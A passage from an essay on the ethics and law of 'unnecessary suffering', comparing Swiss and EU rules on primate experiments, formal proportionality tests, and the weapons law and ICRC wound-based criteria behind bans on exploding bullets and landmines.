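The benefit was therefore low and the burden high, but the judges said this didn't settle the matter, because the ratings weren't numerical values. They added that monkeys are genetically very close to humans and have similar senses, and that the animals' dignity counted too. In the circuits case they also mentioned the large number of monkeys. They concluded that both experiments would cause disproportionate suffering. Sprecher thinks the monkeys' closeness to humans may have been decisive.

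### The test as an inequality

Let S be the suffering an experiment causes, p its chance of success and B the benefit if it succeeds. The expected benefit is then pB. We also need an exchange rate, r, which is the weight at which we trade a unit of suffering against a unit of benefit. The suffering is proportionate if

rS ≤ pB.

Suppose that S is 40, p is 0.05 and B is 1,000 (the numbers are again invented). The expected benefit, pB, is 50. The experiment passes at an exchange rate of 1, where the weighted suffering is 40, but fails at 1.5, where it is 60. The verdict changes at an exchange rate of pB/S, which is 1.25 here.

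| Chance of success (p) | Benefit (B) | Exchange rate (r) | Weighted suffering (rS) | Expected benefit (pB) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 50 | Passes |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 60 | 50 | Fails |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 30 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 700 | 1 | 40 | 35 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 60 | 75 | Passes |

The monkeys suffer equally in every row. Two officials who disagree only about p have a factual disagreement, and they can look at how often similar research has succeeded. Disagreements about r or B are about values, and it is hard to tell which of the two is in dispute because doubling r has the same effect on the verdict as halving B. An official who thinks that monkeys count for a great deal and one who sees little value in theories of the neocortex could therefore both refuse the same experiment.

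If we measure B in units of suffering, such as the suffering a stroke treatment would prevent, r has a fairly clear meaning. At r = 1, a monkey's suffering counts as much as an equal amount of human suffering, which is what Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests implies. Someone who thinks animals count for less will choose a lower rate, and someone who thinks causing suffering is worse than failing to prevent it may choose a higher one. The meaning of r is less clear when the benefit is a theory of the neocortex, because we can't measure how many units of suffering a theory is worth.

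The inequality also helps with the argument about long-term goals. Suppose a treatment worth 1,000 units requires 20 experiments, each causing 40 units of suffering, and the series has a 0.9 chance of success. The series causes 800 units of suffering for an expected benefit of 900, so it passes at r = 1. Comparing all 900 units with the suffering in one experiment would be the distortion that the judges warned against. But an official who credited each experiment only with treatments it produced by itself would refuse all 20, although the series as a whole was proportionate. It would be fairer to credit each experiment with its share of the expected benefit, 45 units, which is slightly more than the suffering it causes.

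In the pasture example, the result of this test for the burn doesn't depend on the agent, as long as someone other than the person holding the iron chooses r and B. But if B includes every kind of benefit, it includes the sadist's pleasure, and a sadist who enjoyed himself enough would pass the test. We could exclude pleasure in cruelty from B, but then we would be deciding which ends count before weighing them, as we must in the legitimate-purpose test.

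### Closeness and dignity

The Swiss judges held that an animal's suffering has more weight the closer the animal is to humans. In terms of the inequality, they used a higher exchange rate r for monkeys than they would have used for rats. They could argue that monkeys probably suffer more than rats in the same situation, since being restrained for hours may be worse for an intelligent animal, but that would justify a higher S rather than a higher r. The officials had already graded the monkeys' suffering, and the health department had used the monkeys' similarity to humans as a reason to interpret their signs of stress as it would interpret a person's. Raising r for the same reason would count the similarity twice.

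If the judges instead meant that the same amount of pain matters more in a monkey than in a rat, they were making a value judgment. They supported it by citing other Swiss laws that distinguish between higher and lower animals. Those laws show that lawmakers shared the view, but not that it is correct.

The monkeys' similarity to humans also made the learning experiment more useful. The experts who supported it said that only humans and monkeys show this kind of learning, so the results would probably apply to people. The judges therefore increased r because of the same similarity that increased p. A researcher who switched to a less similar animal would meet less resistance but learn less about people.

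The Swiss constitution requires lawmakers to take account of the "dignity of the creature" when they regulate gene technology. The judges inferred that animals have dignity in other contexts too, because lawmakers can only take account of something that exists. They added that this dignity isn't the same as human dignity, but that people should in some respects think about other living things as they do about humans.

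EKAH (2001), the Swiss federal ethics committee on biotechnology in animals and plants, and another federal commission took the view that people disregard an animal's dignity when they don't weigh a harm to it at all. On this view, officials can respect a monkey's dignity and still approve such an experiment. The judges likewise denied that they had banned all primate experiments with a severity grade of 2 or 3.

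Considering dignity does make more kinds of harm count, however. Under present Swiss law, as *Neue Wege im Tierversuchsrecht* explains, the burdens on an animal include degradation and excessive use as an instrument, as well as pain and fear. An animal can bear some of these burdens without feeling anything. This may help explain the objection to the parts of the circuits experiment that the monkeys would have spent under anaesthesia. But officials then have to weigh degradation against scientific knowledge, and it's even less clear how much weight degradation should get.

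### The European rules

The EU adopted similar rules a year later in *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), which doesn't apply in Switzerland. The directive requires an independent evaluation to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the project's expected benefits. Researchers may use animals only for listed purposes, which include basic research, and may use monkeys only if no other species would do.

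The European lawmakers ranked purposes differently from the Swiss judges in one respect. In the EU, researchers can use monkeys to develop a treatment only for a debilitating or potentially life-threatening human condition, but this limit doesn't apply to basic research. A project on the structure of the neocortex can therefore reach the weighing stage, while a project to treat a trivial ailment can't, even if the second project is far more likely to help somebody.

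The Directive has four severity classes: "non-recovery" (for animals that never wake from the anaesthetic), "mild", "moderate" and "severe". Under the European Union's criteria, an animal's class depends on the worst effects it is likely to experience after the researchers have done what they can to reduce them. This prevents anyone from averaging one monkey's severe suffering with the milder suffering of others. But the classes only rank severity. An official can't use them to work out whether four monkeys in severe distress are worse than 36 in moderate distress, which the inequality requires.

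The Directive also prohibits procedures that cause severe suffering if the suffering is likely to last a long time and nobody can relieve it. This upper limit would be a baseline if it had no exceptions, because it would apply however large B was. But a national government may provisionally allow such a procedure if it considers this necessary for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons, and the European Commission then reviews the decision.

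Lawmakers thus set a limit that didn't depend on the purpose, and then allowed governments to exceed it for a sufficiently important purpose. The limit still makes exceptions harder to get, since a researcher has to persuade a government and not just a local committee. But in effect, the exception means that suffering beyond the limit can still be justified, though only by a much larger benefit.

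### Who chooses the numbers

In 1986, the British ethologist Patrick Bateson proposed organising these judgments with a cube whose axes were the quality of the research, the certainty of medical benefit and the animals' suffering. Experiments that fell within a solid region of the cube should not go ahead. Severe suffering was acceptable only if research quality and the certainty of benefit were both high. When the suffering was slight, good research could proceed even if it was unlikely to help patients.

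Bateson's cube fits the learning experiment well. The experiment's supporters could point to the quality of the science, but it combined a high burden with a very uncertain medical benefit, so it would probably fall in the solid part. The separate axis for quality also helps committees remember that a badly designed study wastes its animals however important the disease is. But someone has to decide where the solid part begins. Moving that boundary has the same effect as changing r, and the cube includes no rule for placing it.

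Committees can at least check their estimates of success afterwards. In 2011 Bateson chaired a review of a decade of British-funded primate research, which concluded that about nine per cent of the projects had produced no clear scientific, medical or social benefit. The figure gives some support to primate research, but purely scientific results counted as benefits, so the other 91 per cent of projects didn't necessarily help patients.

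The philosophers David DeGrazia and Tom Beauchamp proposed a fuller framework in *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020). Three of their six principles concern the benefits to society:

- No alternative method may be available that is ethically preferable to using animals.
- The expected benefits to people must exceed the costs and risks to people.
- The resulting net benefit must be valuable enough to justify the expected harm to the animals.

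The other three principles protect the animals. Researchers must not harm them unnecessarily, must meet their basic needs and must not make them endure severe suffering for a long time. DeGrazia and Beauchamp allow exceptions to the last two. Like the European lawmakers, they would permit prolonged severe suffering only in extraordinary cases.

Their second principle corrects a common mistake in estimating B, which is to ignore what else the research money could have paid for. An experiment that might help stroke patients has to be compared with, say, hiring more physiotherapists. A project could fail this test even if the harm to the monkeys were left out. The third principle is the proportionality test in words, with "valuable enough" standing in for r. DeGrazia and Beauchamp wanted both scientists and defenders of animals to be able to accept the framework, so it isn't surprising that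 they left the exchange rate open.

They also say that a harm must be both necessary for a scientific purpose and morally justified by it, so a committee that has ruled out every other method still has to ask whether the purpose is worth the harm.

Swiss advisers assessing research on depression in marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, disagreed about its chance of success. EKAH's *Kriterien der Güterabwägung* reports that they unanimously considered treating human depression an important goal. According to EKAH's *Bewertung durch die Kommissionen*, they also agreed, with one abstention, that the burden on the animals was very high. But most thought the research had a very small chance of producing significant results, while some thought it had a medium chance and others felt unable to say. So they could agree about how much depression matters and how badly the marmosets would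 suffer, and still disagree about whether the suffering was proportionate.

### Fox's change of mind

In his 1986 book defending animal experiments, Fox defined necessary suffering as the suffering researchers must cause to get a particular statistically significant result in an "ethically acceptable" experiment. In 1997 he explained why he hadn't thought this circular. By "ethically acceptable" he had meant that people may in general use animals for their own purposes, and that a review committee had approved the details beforehand. The committee would decide whether the experiment was acceptable before anyone asked which suffering it required.

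This is circular if the committee approves an experiment because it causes only necessary suffering, since its members would have to know which suffering is necessary before they could use the definition to find out. They avoid the circle if they compare the total suffering with the expected benefit, as the inequality requires, but then they need an exchange rate between the two, which the definition doesn't supply.

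Fox's account of unnecessary suffering had a different problem. He called suffering unnecessary if it was preventable because the experiment was badly designed, or excessive because the procedure failed to yield important benefits. Taken literally, this makes necessity depend on how an experiment turns out. If 100 experiments each have a 5% chance of success, we should expect about 95 to fail. The suffering in those 95 would then be excessive, even if a committee had been right to approve them all.

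By 1997 Fox had come to reject animal experiments, and he criticised the reasoning behind them as circular. He wrote that researchers assume that a project is necessary and that it requires animals to suffer, then conclude that the suffering is necessary. This argument isn't strictly circular, because if the project were necessary and no gentler method existed, the suffering would be necessary too. Its fault is that it includes no argument that the project is necessary. Swiss officials did ask for such an argument, and the Zurich researchers lost because theirs wasn't strong enough.

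Fox's other objection is harder to answer. In animal research, one group suffers all the harms and another receives all the benefits, which he considered a "model of injustice". The inequality compares totals without regard to who suffers and who gains. Raising the exchange rate doesn't solve the problem. With S at 40 and p at 0.05, even a rate of 10 only means that B must reach 8,000. If it is unjust to make a monkey suffer entirely for other beings' benefit, it remains unjust when the benefit is larger.

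Defenders of research might reply that animals benefit too, through veterinary medicine, but the monkeys in the chair would not. *Neue Wege im Tierversuchsrecht* also observes that only human interests determine which animals are used up and which are cured, since people want to heal a beloved pet or a valuable farm animal. Defenders could add, correctly, that governments often burden some people for the good of others, for example by quarantining travellers. But unlike the monkeys, a traveller may be protected by somebody else's quarantine next year, and can vote against the government that imposed it.

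Fox concluded that researchers should have to justify overriding the obligation not to experiment on animals. He also claimed that none of the suffering people inflict on animals is necessary, which goes too far. A vet may have to hurt a dog to set its broken leg, and the dog benefits.

### What weighing makes public

Supporters of weighing can reply that it at least makes the valuation explicit. Researchers who call an experiment necessary may never say how much weight they give a monkey's thirst. If they have to state the burden, the expected benefit and the chance of success, others can dispute each one. Fox worried that lawmakers had left these decisions to scientists with an interest in continuing their work. The Zurich commission included people from outside research. Officials who rejected its advice had to tell it why, and it could appeal against a permit. It eventually stopped experiments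 that officials had been renewing for years.

Weighing in public also lets people check whether a committee is consistent. Suppose a committee approves an experiment with 40 units of suffering and an expected benefit of 50, but refuses another with the same suffering, in the same species, and an expected benefit of 80. It can't defend both decisions with a single exchange rate, and we can see this without knowing the right rate. But passing this check only requires the committee to satisfy a thin theory. A committee that always counted a unit of suffering as equal to 0.01 units of benefit would be consistent, and would approve almost anything.

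Committees rarely give numbers that anyone could check in this way. The Swiss judges were reluctant to overrule the specialists on the commission and said that officials had considerable discretion. A German court recently went further and decided that it couldn't do the weighing at all. The case concerns a neuroscientist at the University of Bremen who has used monkeys since 1997 and whose work Sprecher compared to the learning experiment. Officials first refused to renew his permit in 2008, as DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen* recounts, but he eventually won that dispute. They refused a new application in 2023.

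In March 2026 the city's administrative court let him continue for the time being, according to its press release, *Erneuter Eilantrag auf Fortführung von Tierversuchen an der Universität Bremen* (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2026). The judges found that officials still hadn't collected enough evidence to assess either the animals' suffering or the importance of the research, so nobody could weigh one against the other. Since they still had to make an interim decision, they compared the harm of stopping the research with the harm of letting it go on. They considered the damage to the research more serious than the animals' burden, which they couldn't rate above moderate on the available evidence, but they forbade invasive procedures on ten new animals.

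The judges had therefore weighed suffering against science after all, using the same poor evidence. They may have had no choice, since refusing to decide would also have ended the research. But when nobody knows S or B very well, the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. Fox's rule requires researchers to justify overriding the obligation not to experiment, so under that rule the same lack of evidence would have counted against the scientist.

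### When the options change

All these calculations compare an experiment with doing nothing, but researchers increasingly have other options. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs often tested on monkeys, in favour of methods such as computer models and lab-grown human cells. The agency hoped to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy that included cutting the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35 per cent by 2030. The European Commission planned to finish a roadmap in early 2026 for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessments.

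A new method can make suffering unnecessary without any change in what people value. Suppose that a method without animals has a chance q of achieving the same benefit, and that researchers will use one method or the other. The animals' suffering then buys only the difference between the two chances, so the test becomes

rS ≤ (p − q)B.

In the example with S at 40, p at 0.05 and B at 1,000, the experiment passed at r = 1 when the alternative was doing nothing. If the alternative is a new method with a 0.02 chance of success, the expected gain from using monkeys falls from 50 to 30, which is less than S, so the experiment fails even though using monkeys is still more likely to provide the answer.

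Governments partly decide which options exist. Under the EU Directive, researchers must use a satisfactory alternative wherever possible, but the strictest ban on an animal procedure applies only once EU law recognises another method for getting the result. A laboratory test can therefore exist for years before the animal test it could replace becomes clearly illegal. Someone also has to pay for developing and checking new methods. Animal suffering that may be necessary for a researcher today was avoidable for a government that could have funded an alternative ten years ago and didn't.

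According to Sprecher, Eric Rouiller, who worked with monkeys at the University of Fribourg, called the Zurich judgments a Pyrrhic victory because researchers would move their experiments to countries with weaker animal protection. If he was right, refusing a permit might not reduce total suffering. Zurich's officials could reasonably answer that they were responsible for what they permitted, since otherwise almost any cruelty would be acceptable if somebody elsewhere would do worse.

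The plans of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern safety tests, where the aim is fairly easy to state and a regulator can check whether a new method gives the right answer. They would help less with the learning experiment, because cells in a dish can't practise telling two lines apart. Human volunteers can, and scientists can scan their brains while they do it. Volunteers may replace the monkeys in at least part of the work if the aim is to understand how sight improves with practice. But scans can't record single nerve cells in several areas of the brain for a year as sight improves, so researchers with that aim would still need monkeys.

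## Weapons law: one lawful purpose and a medical baseline

Whether the Zurich researchers needed monkeys depended on what they chose to study. Governments at war have less freedom to choose their ends, at least in law. In 1868 delegates from most of Europe's powers agreed in St Petersburg that a state at war has only one legitimate aim, to weaken the enemy's military forces. On this view, a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if it hurts soldiers more than that aim requires, whatever else a general might want the weapon to achieve.

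In the 1990s, doctors working with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, tried to identify unnecessary suffering in another way, by counting wounds.

### The exploding bullet

The St Petersburg conference concerned a new kind of bullet. In 1863 the Russian army had introduced one that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 its designers had a version that also exploded in something soft, such as a human body. The Tsar's government didn't want to use this version or face it and proposed that everyone give it up.

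The preamble to the St Petersburg Declaration states that disabling as many men as possible is enough to weaken an army. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" do more than this purpose requires. The delegates therefore renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

Here the end E is to put a soldier out of action, and the option set O includes an ordinary rifle bullet. Since the ordinary bullet achieves E, the additional injury from the explosion is gratuitous. Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), justifies the ban in the same way, arguing that gunfire has already disabled the soldier, so any further harm to him is unnecessary. The weight limit fits this reasoning too. An artillery shell weighs more than 400 grammes, and a bursting shell can disable several men or wreck a gun when a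 solid shot might not.

The argument depends on how the delegates described the purpose of war. If the purpose were to kill enemy soldiers, an exploding bullet might serve it better than an ordinary one, and some of the extra injury would be necessary. If it were to frighten the enemy into surrender, horrible wounds would be useful. American courts use similar reasoning to rule out disembowelling, since they treat death as the only purpose of an execution.

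The delegates didn't say how long a soldier has to stay disabled. A man who recovers from a bullet wound may be fighting again within months, so a government could argue that permanent injuries weaken the enemy more. In 1990 the ICRC learned that weapon designers were developing lasers to blind soldiers, on the theory that blinding a man was better than killing him. States banned blinding lasers in 1995. The reasoning of 1868 doesn't clearly support that ban, because blinding soldiers weakens an army.

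### From the designer's aim to the weapon's nature

Governments turned the reasoning of 1868 into a general rule at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. The authentic French text prohibited weapons "propres à causer des maux superflus", meaning weapons of a nature to cause superfluous harm, whatever their designers intended. In 1907 the English translators wrote "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that a weapon is lawful unless its designer meant it to cause needless pain. That resembles the test Justice Thomas proposed for methods of execution.

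Governments corrected the English wording in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Unlike most of the modern law of war, this rule mainly protects soldiers. The Protocol also requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be illegal before adopting it.

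Suppose one soldier shoots at an enemy out of duty and another because he enjoys hurting people. Both break the rule if they fire exploding bullets, and neither does if they fire ordinary ones, so the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's goals. The states achieved this by agreeing on one lawful purpose, without ranking the things that people might want.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, applied the rule in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It defined unnecessary suffering as "harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". The judges thought using nuclear weapons was scarcely compatible with the law protecting soldiers and civilians, and concluded that it would generally be illegal. But they said they couldn't decide whether it would be illegal in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.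 They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president used his casting vote to adopt it.

The judges considered several rules, including those that protect civilians, so they weren't ruling on unnecessary suffering alone. Even so, their uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the view that states had fixed the lawful purpose in advance. Radiation burns a soldier just as badly whether his enemy is fighting for survival or for a strip of land. If survival might affect whether using the weapon is lawful, then the stakes of the war matter as well as whether the weapon weakens the enemy's forces.

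### Two readings of the rule

Lawyers often describe the ban on unnecessary suffering as a proportionality test. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, thinks this is confused. He imagines an enemy who is about to kill 1,000 soldiers on the just side. Either of two weapons is certain to stop him, but the harsher one would leave him in pain for life. The only thing wrong with the harsher weapon is that it clearly causes unnecessary suffering, since the milder one would work as well. That suffering isn't disproportionate, because saving 1,000 innocent lives outweighs one attacker's lifelong pain.

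McMahan is right about this case. But if the rule requires only the least harmful means, it permits any weapon, however terrible, that does something no gentler weapon can do. Stucki (2023), in *Animal Warfare Law and the Need for an Animal Law of Peace*, describes a broader reading, on which suffering is also unnecessary if it is out of proportion to the military advantage. She points out that states prohibit poison even though it may have some military value. The broader reading can explain that ban, but applying it requires weighing soldiers' suffering against military advantage, and so deciding what that advantage is worth.

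### What the advantage is for

Hurka argues that only some benefits can help to justify the harm done in a war. These are mainly the benefits of achieving a just cause, such as resisting aggression or stopping a genocide. Once a state has such a cause, certain other aims count too, including disarming the aggressor and deterring future aggressors. Entertaining soldiers who are bored with training, inspiring great art or ending a recession may be real benefits of a war, but they don't help to justify it.

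He also suggests that the same kind of benefit may count or not depending on how it comes about. Suppose Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil. Preventing the damage to the world economy would have been a reason to fight him, because that benefit would have come from ending his conquests. An economic boom caused by orders for tanks would not have been a reason, since it would have come only from the means used to end them. This account of which ends count is far more detailed than anything the delegates in St Petersburg had to agree on.

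An aggressor without a just cause produces none of the relevant benefits, so Hurka concludes that nothing its soldiers do in the war can be proportionate or necessary. He also concludes that the same harm to civilians could be permissible in a war against Nazi Germany but not in the Falklands War, because much less was at stake in the Falklands.

McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, makes a similar argument about civilians who die as a side effect of attacks. The law compares their deaths with the military advantage the attackers expect. But he argues that a military advantage has value only if it helps to achieve something good. If a man murders his rich uncle, nobody weighs the inheritance against the uncle's death. Likewise, a military advantage was good for the Nazis, but this kind of good can't offset harm to innocent people.

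Both philosophers are mainly concerned with harm to civilians, but their objection also applies when a crueller weapon works slightly better. In the earlier self-defence example, the extra harm of option A was necessary only if the loss from failure, V, exceeded 80. If an invader's failure is no loss from an impartial point of view, V is zero, and the totals are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for staying at home.

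Part of the weapons rule survives this objection. McMahan accepts that if two methods are equally likely to achieve a military aim, even soldiers with an unjust aim should choose the one that does less harm to bystanders. The same reasoning applies to exploding bullets. An invader has no right to shoot at the defenders, but he acts even worse if he tears a man apart with a bullet that disables him no better than an ordinary one. As with methods of execution, though, this requirement no longer rules out the crueller option once that option has any advantage, and armies seldom want a crueller weapon that has no advantage.

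### Why both sides have the same rule

The usual reply is that both sides will obey the rule only if it applies regardless of whose cause is just. Some soldiers will fight in unjust wars whatever the law says. If lawyers told them every shot they fired was illegal, they might decide they had nothing to lose by using the worst weapons available. Most of them also believe their cause is just. If the law allowed only the just side to use a crueller weapon, both sides would probably use it.

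McMahan doubts that a neutral rule restrains people as much as its defenders suppose. A soldier who wrongly believed in his cause could weigh the harm to civilians against the good he imagined he was doing, and he might restrain himself at least as much as he does now. But McMahan had earlier raised the possibility that people who think they are serving justice feel less inhibited about harming the innocent. This is an empirical question, but it can't be tested by repeating the same war under different rules.

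He worries more about enforcement. If fighting for an unjust cause were a crime, the victors might have to put an entire army on trial, and soldiers who expected punishment might keep fighting instead of surrendering. He therefore looks for another neutral way to judge whether an attack causes disproportionate harm to civilians.

McMahan rejects the option of comparing the civilians an attack kills with the people it immediately saves, because many justified attacks save nobody immediately, and because saving an aggressor's soldiers allows them to continue their aggression. Another option was to consider the good that soldiers could reasonably expect to achieve. In 2003, for example, American soldiers could reasonably have believed they were removing Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. But this doesn't work for soldiers whose mistake is moral, such as those who think another race ought not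 to exist, because no supposed benefit of killing its members could be set against the harm to anyone else.

In 2016 McMahan thought keeping the present law was probably the least bad choice. In the later essay, he suspected that it might eventually be better to declare participation in unjust wars illegal without punishing ordinary soldiers for it.

The argument from obedience gives governments a good reason to keep a neutral rule about weapons, but it only concerns which rule would work best. It doesn't show that the suffering of an invader's victims is necessary in any sense that would help to justify what he does to them.

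The neutral purpose of weakening the enemy also depends on what people want. Delegates could agree on it because every army shares it, so the rule resembles the opinion poll in the town of sadists, with governments as the voters. The governments at St Petersburg at least had a reason to be careful, since any government that permitted exploding bullets had to expect its own soldiers to be hit by them.

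### A comparison with animal welfare law

Stucki compares the law of war with animal welfare law. In both cases, lawmakers tried to make an existing violent practice less cruel without ending it. The governments that signed the Hague Convention of 1907 wanted to reduce the evils of war as far as military needs allowed. Swiss law protects the welfare of animals as far as the purpose of using them allows. Under both, a court asks whether an act was necessary for an accepted purpose, not whether the purpose itself was necessary.

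Weapons law accepts only a military purpose, whereas the list of legitimate reasons for hurting animals is, according to one legal scholar, practically endless. Separate rules, above all the United Nations' ban on the use of force, determine whether a state may go to war. Stucki thinks animal law also lacks equivalent rules. She proposes a similar "law of peace" for animals, which would include rights and restrict the practices that welfare laws now take for granted.

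Her comparison also helps explain why the argument from obedience doesn't extend to animals. The weapons rule applies regardless of either side's cause because both sides are armed and each needs a reason to restrain itself. Hurka adds that soldiers who volunteer accept that the enemy may kill them, much as boxers accept being hit. Cattle have accepted no such risk, and a farmer who stops dehorning them gets no restraint from them in return. A court that declines to ask whether dehorning is worthwhile therefore needs a different justification.

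### Counting the wounded

The Red Cross doctors began with injuries instead of purposes. Surgeons in war zones had noticed that some weapons caused much worse injuries than others. A buried anti-personnel mine usually destroys the foot or leg of the person who steps on it. On average, these injuries took twice as many operations and four times as many blood transfusions to treat as injuries from other weapons.

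In March 1996 an ICRC symposium in Montreux concluded that doctors should help define unnecessary suffering objectively. This led to the SIrUS Project, whose name comes from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The surgeon Robin Coupland edited its report, which the ICRC published in September 1997.

Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), explains that the project considered what a weapon does to people before how it works. Earlier treaties had banned particular technologies, and engineers could find ways around the bans. In 1899, for example, states banned dum-dum bullets, which have an exposed lead tip and expand in the body. A manufacturer could then design a faster legal bullet that might cause equally large wounds.

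The experts considered only effects that follow from a weapon's design. A sniper who aims at people's heads will kill more people than a soldier who fires wildly with the same rifle, but that difference comes from how the rifle is used. A mine that goes off under a person's foot will injure the foot no matter who laid it.

The ICRC had records of 26,636 people treated in its hospitals for weapon injuries. The experts combined these with military medical publications covering about fifty years. They found that weapons that use explosions or projectiles and do not target a particular part of the body killed no more than 22 per cent of their victims in the field. Of those who reached hospital, no more than 5 per cent died there, and fewer than 10 per cent had grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification. Surgeons could treat most of the injuries with well-established methods.

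The experts turned these findings into four criteria and proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produces an effect that meets any one of them.

| Criterion | What common weapons did | Examples of weapons that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | No such effect specific to the weapon | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, buried mines |
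| More than 25% die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | At most 22% and 5% | Exploding bullets, buried mines |
| Grade 3 wounds | Under 10% of those reaching hospital | Exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets, buried mines |
| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Mostly treatable | Blinding lasers |

The 22 per cent figure comes from the ICRC's 1999 account, while the 1997 criterion used a limit of 25 per cent. According to Coupland, every weapon that states had already prohibited met at least one criterion. The criteria don't mention anyone's goals, so unlike the other tests, they seem to offer a measure of unnecessary suffering that a doctor could apply without knowing why anybody was fighting.

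### A baseline made from ordinary weapons

The experts had measured the effects of weapons that armies commonly used. These figures form a baseline that can show whether a new weapon is unusually harmful. But an unusual amount of suffering is unnecessary only if the usual amount is about as much as war requires, and the hospital records couldn't show that.

Suppose dum-dum bullets give 30 per cent of surviving victims grade 3 wounds (an invented figure). If states had never banned them and every army had used them for a century, the experts would have found that same rate for ordinary bullets. They would presumably have set the limit there, and dum-dum bullets would have passed. The limit is low partly because earlier governments had already decided that such bullets were unnecessary.

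Ordinary rifle bullets are also very close to the limit. Of 5,138 patients with bullet wounds, 509 (9.9 per cent) had grade 3 wounds. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 9.1 to 10.7 per cent, so the true figure could be above 10 per cent. If the experts had counted a few more large wounds, they would probably have raised the limit rather than called the rifle an unlawful weapon.

Armies commonly used buried mines too, but the experts left these out of the baseline. In one set of 8,762 patients, mines had injured 3,028, of whom 890 had lost a limb or needed an amputation. Coupland's reason for the exclusion was that conventional weapons aren't designed to target a specific part of the body. He observed that people find it especially abhorrent when designers use knowledge of the body to attack it. This may be a good reason to treat mines differently, but the experts didn't get it from the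 counts.

The criteria also give some strange results. A weapon that can destroy a tank often kills the crew, so it seems to meet the second criterion. Coupland replies that the criterion can't decide this case, because armies need such weapons. In the pasture example, a baseline that allowed ear tags and injections but not burns would rule out the vet's burn along with the rancher's and the sadist's. We could make an exception for the vet only by asking what the burn was for, as Coupland does with the anti-tank weapon.

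The opposite problem arises with a gas that briefly makes soldiers unconscious and has no lasting effects. Coupland thinks it debatable whether the first and fourth criteria apply to such a weapon. He reasonably doubts that it could exist, since nobody can control the dose on a battlefield, and soldiers might use the gas to make their enemies easier to shoot. But if it worked as promised, it would cause less suffering than a rifle. If the criteria still rule it out, they measure how unfamiliar an injury is rather than how bad it is.

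These figures do help answer the claim that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. Coupland points out that ordinary weapons don't kill everyone they hit. If 100 soldiers are hit and die at the highest observed rates, 22 die in the field and about 4 of the remaining 78 die in hospital. The alternative to blinding 100 soldiers is therefore about 26 deaths and 74 wounded survivors. This is a fairer comparison than blindness against certain death, but the figures don't establish which outcome is worse.

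### How the project ended

In May 1999 the ICRC discussed the criteria with government and medical experts, and that autumn it submitted revised proposals to an international conference in Geneva. A state reviewing a weapon would first establish whether its design caused any of the listed effects. If it did, the state would weigh those effects against the weapon's military utility and ask whether it could reasonably achieve the same purpose by other lawful means that didn't cause them.

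The medical baseline would determine which weapons needed a justification, but no longer whether suffering was unnecessary. States would judge the justification by a proportionality test and a least-harmful-means test. This could still be useful, because a government that wanted a weapon certain to cause blindness would have to explain why, and doctors could check its claims about the injuries. But the final decision would again depend on the weapon's purpose and how much that purpose mattered.

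Doctors supported the project. The World Medical Association asked its members to endorse the criteria, and by April 1999 thirteen national medical associations and sixteen other medical institutions had done so. Governments were more sceptical. Many of their experts thought lists of medical effects gave too little weight to military necessity, and the ICRC withdrew the project in 2001 after another meeting with them. In its 2006 guide to reviewing new weapons, the ICRC still told states to consider death rates, permanent injuries and whether doctors could treat the wounds, but set no numerical limits.

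### The return of the landmine

The campaign against anti-personnel mines was more successful. In 1997 governments adopted a treaty that bans them outright, mainly because mines injure civilians as well as soldiers and keep doing so long after a war ends. The treaty has no exception for military need, so a country that thinks it needs mines has to withdraw from it.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the treaty. They cited the growing threat from Russia and Belarus and said their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced the same plan in April. The withdrawals took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, in January 2026 for Finland and in February 2026 for Poland. Ukraine, which couldn't complete a withdrawal while it was at war, said in July 2025 it was suspending the treaty's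 operation.

These governments argued from military need and didn't claim that surgeons had exaggerated the injuries. A mine still did the same damage to a foot as in 1997, but the danger of invasion had grown, and with it the loss the governments expected if their defences failed. This raised V in the earlier calculation, so a weapon that had seemed unnecessary could now seem necessary.

The purpose had also narrowed from weakening an enemy's forces to slowing infantry along Finland's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long, at a price Finland can afford. Fewer weapons can do that. Alternatives such as anti-vehicle mines, sensors and artillery might do part of the job with less harm to people on foot. Whether they do enough is partly a question for military engineers, but it also depends on how much extra risk a country should accept to avoid maiming invading soldiers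 and its own civilians.

On Hurka's view, the protection that mines gave Finland would count in their favour because Finland would have a just cause, resisting aggression. The same protection would count for nothing if an invader used mines to hold land it had seized. Article 35(2) still applies to the countries that have left the mine treaty, but it applies to both uses in the same way. If military need makes the injuries from a Finnish mine necessary under that rule, an invader with the same need can lay the same mine.

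## Routine farming practice: custom and other baselines

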